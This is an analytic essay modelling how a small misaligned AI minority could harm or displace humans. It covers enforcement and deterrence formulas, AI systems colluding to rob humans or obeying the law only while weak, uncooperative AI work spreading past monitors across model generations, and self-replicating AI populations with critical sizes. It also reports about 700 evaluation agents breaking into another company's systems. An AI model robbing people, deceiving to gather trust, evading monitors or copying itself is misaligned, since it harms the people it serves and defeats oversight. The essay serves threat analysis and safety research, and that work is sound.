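Piracy was about as easy to punish as a serious crime can be. Hardly any government supported the pirates. A captured ship sat at anchor off a known stretch of coast while its owners negotiated, so everyone could see the crime and roughly where the criminals were. Pirates had to attack repeatedly to make money, which gave navies and shipowners time to learn. Most of the damage was also reversible, since pirates wanted a ransom and needed the ship and crew intact.

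A simple formula captures three of these features. Suppose each harmful act does damage h, the majority stops the agent for good with probability p each time it acts, and people later recover a fraction r of the loss. The agent acts 1/p times on average before the majority stops it, so the expected harm is

h(1 − r)/p.

In the next table, the agent has 1% of all resources.

| What the agent does | Harm per act | Chance of stopping it after each act | Fraction recovered | Expected harm |
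|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small thefts that people notice | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Small thefts that people rarely notice | 0.1% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| One act that ruins a fifth of everything | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

In the first case, enforcement limits the harm to a tenth of the agent's share. In the second, each theft is just as small, but the agent can continue for so long that the total harm is five times its share. In the third, the majority always catches the agent, but too late to reduce the harm. To prevent a single irreversible act, the majority has to intervene earlier, for example by inspecting the agent's work or guarding dangerous materials.

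The threat of punishment might also prevent such an act, but small agents have little to lose. Suppose an agent with a share s of resources loses that share and anything it gained if the majority catches it, which happens with probability p. The agent then expects to profit from any act that would gain it more than ps/(1 − p). If p is 90%, an agent with 1% of all resources would have to gain more than 9% of them, while an agent with 0.01% would have to gain only more than 0.09%. A possible gain of 1% would therefore tempt each of a hundred agents with 0.01%, but not a single agent with 1%.

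Prison can penalize even a person who owns nothing. An AI system might not care about confinement, or about being shut down if copies of it kept running elsewhere. No penalty deters an agent that wants destruction for its own sake, such as the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

The majority must also be willing to stop the minority. If most enforcers share the offender's hidden flaw, as copies of one AI model might, there may be no such majority.

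### Would AI systems defend property?

Some people who write about AI expect powerful AI systems to uphold the law out of self-interest, even if they don't care about humans. Trade is much safer than trying to take over the world. An AI that could earn a fortune by selling its work would gain little from robbing people who were much poorer than it was, and it would have reason to fear the precedent. People over eighty could do little to stop society from confiscating their savings, but it doesn't, partly because everyone else would fear being next. Newer AI systems will eventually replace today's most capable ones, so today's systems may want laws that will protect the weak by then.

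This reasoning protected the quarter-holders in Jordan's game, where a player refuses to join a robbery because it expects to become the next victim.

Critics reply that AI systems could agree to rob only humans. If they all understood that the robbery would stop there, none would need to fear being next. Humans would have little to offer for protection once AI could do all useful work more cheaply. An AI might also obey the law only while it was weak, gathering wealth and trust until nobody could punish it.

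Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and nine equally rich AI systems own the rest. If the nine divide the humans' wealth equally among themselves at no cost, each AI's share rises from (1 − h)/9 to 1/9. Suppose the robbery also weakens the law, so that each AI then has a chance q of having all its wealth destroyed in fighting. Its expected wealth after the robbery is (1 − q)/9, so an AI that cares only about expected wealth gains from the robbery if q is less than h. If the lost wealth went to the other AI systems instead of being destroyed, each would still expect 1/9, and the risk wouldn't deter such an AI.

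If humans own 10% of resources, the AI systems will leave them alone if robbing them would give each AI more than a 10% risk of losing everything. If humans own 1%, a risk of just over 1% is enough to protect them. The risk of losing everything therefore protects a small human share better than a large one, because there is less to steal. But if the AI systems are confident that they can rob humans without endangering one another, even a tiny human share is unsafe.

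The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI systems could believe that, after robbing humans, they would not go on to rob one another. They might not believe this if they have conflicting aims, differ greatly in power and expect newer systems to surpass them. It is more believable if most of them are copies of one model, since copies that share a goal may have little reason to rob one another.

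AI systems that kept the law perfectly could still come to own nearly everything by working and investing, because property law protects what people already own but doesn't stop their share from shrinking. People might be far richer than today and still hold a tiny fraction of all resources. How much they would lose depends on how easily their wants can be satisfied.

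## How a small share grows or shrinks

The law allows a misaligned agent's share of resources to grow while people's share shrinks. An agent that started with 1% of the world's resources could end up with most of them without theft, threats or destruction, if its resources grew faster than everyone else's for long enough.

Suppose the agent's growth rate exceeds everyone else's by g a year, with continuous growth. After t years, the ratio of its resources to theirs has risen by a factor of e^(gt). That ratio starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, which takes

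ln(99)/g

years.

| Growth advantage per year | Years from 0.1% to half | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 691 | 460 | 220 |
| 5 percentage points | 138 | 92 | 44 |
| 50 percentage points | 14 | 9 | 4 |

Cutting an agent's starting share from 1% to 0.1% delays the day it holds half of all resources by 46 years if its resources grow 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, but by less than five years if they grow 50 points faster. Halving the agent's growth advantage doubles the time it takes to reach half, whatever its starting share. An agent that grows 5 points more slowly than everyone else falls from 1% to about 0.01% in 92 years.

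At any given date, a constant growth advantage has amplified the agent's starting share. If the agent's resources grow 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the ratio of its resources to theirs grows about 12-fold in 50 years. A starting share of 0.1% becomes 1.2%, 1% becomes 11%, and 10% becomes 58%. Splitting the agent into a hundred parts doesn't change their combined share, provided each part keeps the same advantage.

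If others can copy whatever makes the agent grow, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, it has no lasting advantage and its share stays at 1%. But large relative gains can happen. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A similar rise would take the agent from 1% to 8%.

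### Saving for the long run

An agent can also increase its share by saving more than others. People could do the same but may not want to. In Christiano's example, an AI invests its one unit of resources in long-run influence while people invest only 9.9 of their 99, so the AI makes about 9% of the total investment.

Christiano expects the AI to make this gain only once. We can think of people's 9.9 units as a separate fund that grows as fast as the AI's unit, because both are fully invested. As people use up their other 89.1 units, the AI's share of all wealth rises to 9% and stays there.

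The AI's share would rise every year if people also spent nine tenths of their yearly investment earnings. If investments return 5% a year, the AI's wealth would grow at 5% and people's at only 0.5%. The AI's share of all wealth would then rise from 1% to half in about 102 years.

Christiano also suggested that the majority could recover the gain through taxes. Suppose a government takes half of all long-run savings and returns the money to everyone in proportion to their total wealth. If people save everything they get back, the AI's share of long-run resources falls from 9% to 5%. But if they save only a tenth of it, as they did before, the AI's share stays at 9%. The tax reduces the AI's share only if it makes people save more, or if the government can tax the misaligned AI alone.

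Wei Dai thought Christiano was too relaxed about this. He argued that if people would, on reflection, want to give the long run much more weight than they do now, even a single gain by unaligned AI could mean losing much of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long run, and particularly that they might give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If people handed over a tenth of their 99%, that transfer alone would raise the misaligned share from 1% to 10.9%.

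### Growth that speeds up with size

So far, an agent's growth rate hasn't depended on its size. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

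In the simplest case, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where k determines how strongly size affects growth. The next table applies this to two economies that have no contact with each other, one with 99 units of output and one with 1. The larger starts by growing at 3% a year, so the smaller starts at 0.03%.

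| Year | Growth rate of the larger | Output of the larger | Output of the smaller | Smaller one's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 248 | 1.006 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 30% | 990 | 1.009 | 0.1% |
| 33 | 300% | 9,900 | 1.010 | 0.01% |

A misaligned agent in the smaller economy loses nearly all its influence, although its output never falls. The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it can describe only the period before growth reaches physical limits.

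Under this formula, the economy that starts out larger ends up with almost all output, even if its lead is narrow. If the two economies start with 51 and 49 units, the smaller grows about 25-fold by the time the larger's output becomes infinite. Harm from displacement by a separate agent therefore jumps when the agent's starting share passes half of all output.

Trade changes this, because economies that trade extensively grow at roughly the same rate. An agent with 1% of resources that trades freely with everyone else grows as fast as they do and keeps its 1%. To reduce its share, the majority would have to trade among themselves and exclude the agent. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so it couldn't outgrow everyone else by refusing to trade. The countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the American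 share to about 70%, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

Leaving the trading system would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, many countries contribute to making computer chips. But if output were doubling every year or even every week, a country could soon make up for a large temporary loss from leaving.

A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 51 of 100 equal traders outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. This resembles Jordan's game, in which players refuse to join a robbery if they expect to be the next victims. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

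### A small agent in the right industry

An agent with a small share of resources can benefit from accelerating growth if it leads the industry that drives it. Suppose that industry uses 1.5 of the world's 100 units of resources, and a misaligned agent has put its one unit there. The agent then holds two thirds of the industry with 1% of the world's resources.

If growth in the industry follows the same formula, and the agent's part starts out growing at 30% a year, its rivals' part starts out growing at 15%. After 3.3 years the agent's part has grown a hundredfold, to as much as the whole world had at the start, while its rivals' part has only doubled. This outcome depends on others being slow to invest. The rest of the world could prevent it by moving another 0.6 units into the industry at the beginning, because the rivals would then have 1.1 units to the agent's one.

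Forethought considers a similar case in which one company has a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. If the company acquires $1 trillion of it, or about 0.25%, and doubles it every month, it will have $512 trillion after nine months.

Forethought originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could match human workers. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew, and its rivals would probably have caught up in AI by then. In a later note, Forethought thought much faster doubling was more plausible if the company first used AI to improve its own software. It still thinks the scenario is unlikely, because the company would also have to keep governments from intervening.

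### How quickly others can copy

Forethought's main doubt about its argument is that technology spreads. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model partly by copying and improving on American training methods. Competitors can also train models on the output of a commercial AI, or take apart a robot to learn how it works.

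Copying by others can stop an agent's technological lead from growing without limit, but it doesn't remove the lead. Suppose the agent's technology improves at a rate g each year, while followers advance only by copying, which closes a fraction c of the gap each year. The followers' technology eventually settles at c/(c + g) of the agent's level. If the agent improves by 10% a year and followers close 20% of the gap, its technology settles at 1.5 times their level. If it improves by 100% a year, the ratio is six. If output is proportional to technology, an agent with 1% of resources would produce 1.5% of world output in the first case and 5.7% in the second.

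A leader could try to prevent copying, but Forethought thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort. AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. For example, American AI might design better robots that German workers build in German factories.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried to. It thinks this would most likely happen through the United States and its allies extending their existing export controls on AI chips. An economic lead might be temporary, because others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. The leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled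 the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth.

### When AI builds the next AI

A misaligned share can also grow within a population of AI systems that help build their successors. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has a quantitative model of this process that divides AI's work on building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. A single system can do both. Uncooperative work includes behaviour that a thorough later audit would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to make future systems uncooperative too.

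The model's main variable is the uncooperative share of all AI work. It rises when cooperative AI or people accidentally build uncooperative systems, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and when uncooperative work reproduces itself. It falls when developers detect misbehaviour and fix it. The model also includes the ratio of human to AI work and whether monitoring improves faster than systems become opaque.

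EleutherAI's central assumption is that cooperative and uncooperative work reproduce themselves equally well, apart from leakage. It justifies this partly by the strategy-stealing assumption. But leakage only goes from cooperative to uncooperative work, because mistakes tend to make systems less cooperative.

We can see the effect of leakage in a much simpler version of the model. Suppose AI does all the work of building each new generation. In every generation, a fraction k of cooperative work produces uncooperative work by accident, and uncooperative work reproduces itself in full. Developers then detect and correct a fraction f of the uncooperative work. If the uncooperative share is now q, the next generation's share is

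(1 − f)(q + k(1 − q)).

The share eventually settles at k(1 − f)/(f + k(1 − f)). The next table uses EleutherAI's central leakage estimate of 6.2%, and half of that, 3.1%.

| Misbehaviour corrected | Long-run uncooperative share, 6.2% leakage | Long-run uncooperative share, 3.1% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 6% | 3% |

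The formula for the long-run result doesn't include the starting share, so a population that starts with no uncooperative work reaches the same result as one that starts with 50%. EleutherAI likewise finds that changing the initial uncooperative share in its full model doesn't keep the outcome safe.

In the full model's central case, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It stays low at first because people still do most of the work, which leaves uncooperative AI few chances to reproduce itself. The share crosses 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high-risk, when AI does about ten times as much work as people. At recent growth rates, that would happen about 1.4 years after AI first does as much work as people.

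The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The long-run share falls below 10% with any one of these changes:

- leakage is about half the central estimate;
- uncooperative work reproduces itself less than 70% as well as cooperative work;
- monitoring is about three times as effective;
- developers fix known problems about six times as fast.

When EleutherAI drew uncertain parameters at random from ranges it thought reasonable, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of cases. When leakage and reproduction were allowed to vary over time, the share stayed below 10% in only 20% to 29% of cases.

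The 25% estimate is probably best treated as an illustration. EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% and assumes that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. It also assumes that all misbehaviour is self-reproducing, which isn't true of today's systems. If only a tenth of it were, the long-run share would be about 1.5%. The model also leaves out what people might do if they saw the uncooperative share rising, such as moving resources from building AI to correcting it. If that worked, the share might never reach 25%.

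### Which AI systems people choose to restore

People also influence future AI by deciding which systems to run, repair and pay for. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how this could make helpful systems spread even though helping people takes resources. In the model, aligned copies of an AI spend some of their resources helping people, while self-directed copies use everything to make more copies. Because the copies share an AI model and infrastructure, one failure can affect them all, and people may then prefer to restore the aligned ones.

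Suppose the number of self-directed copies doubles in each ordinary period, while the number of aligned copies stays the same. A failure occurs every fourth period, after which people restore all the aligned copies and none of the self-directed ones.

| Fraction aligned in every period | Size after three ordinary periods | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

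The mixed population grows fastest in the long run, and with these numbers the best mix is half aligned and half self-directed copies. But this depends on people telling the two kinds apart. If they restored 40% or more of the self-directed copies by mistake, a population with no aligned copies would grow fastest.

Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their model and describe several ways the advantage of alignment could disappear. AI systems may come to depend less on people, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small fraction of them. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. This free-rider problem, which Olson described, could let a small self-directed share grow until it dominated.

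### AI systems that copy themselves

In some forecasts, misaligned AI spreads by copying itself from computer to computer. *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that departs from the better-known *AI 2027*, describes a first wave of such systems in mid-2026. In the scenario, there are about 100,000 of them by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. About 3% of the November systems have destructive goals, while most try to make money.

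The real world hasn't followed that timeline. In October 2026, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) said that nobody had yet observed a population explosion of AI agents. That month, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic which suggest that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. Stronger models could already complete the whole process in simplified tests, while smaller ones could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

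Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days. If it doubled every five days and lost no copies, one copy would become a million in about 100 days. But a million small models on devices such as television boxes would have only a small share of the world's computing power, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how much harm they could do.

A population grows only if it adds copies faster than it loses them. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, agents try to gain access to more computers, and a successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile, a fraction μ of the agents disappears in each period, for example because they lose access or run out of computing power. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the population grows when

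κp > μ.

If agents work independently, p doesn't depend on how many there are. Large and small populations then grow or shrink at the same rate, so splitting a population doesn't change its growth rate. But if agents work together, a larger group is more likely to succeed. This creates a critical size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

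In the researchers' example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs to succeed 20% of the time to keep its numbers steady. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so 32 agents succeed 12% of the time, and about 463 agents reach 20%. A thousand agents would therefore multiply if they worked together but die out if they were split into ten separate groups of 100.

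The critical size is very sensitive to how fast defenders remove agents and how often the agents succeed. If defenders removed agents faster, so that the group had to succeed 25% of the time to avoid shrinking, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. If better models raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, it would fall to about 90. A modest improvement in the model could therefore make a shrinking population of the same size start to grow.

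Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and they don't know whether any existing population is near its critical size. The model also assumes that agents never run out of computers to take over. But some of the conditions it describes already exist. Lo and Zhao describe an incident in 2026 in which about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has also run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover teams of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers test larger groups in controlled conditions before using them, and repeat the tests for each new model.
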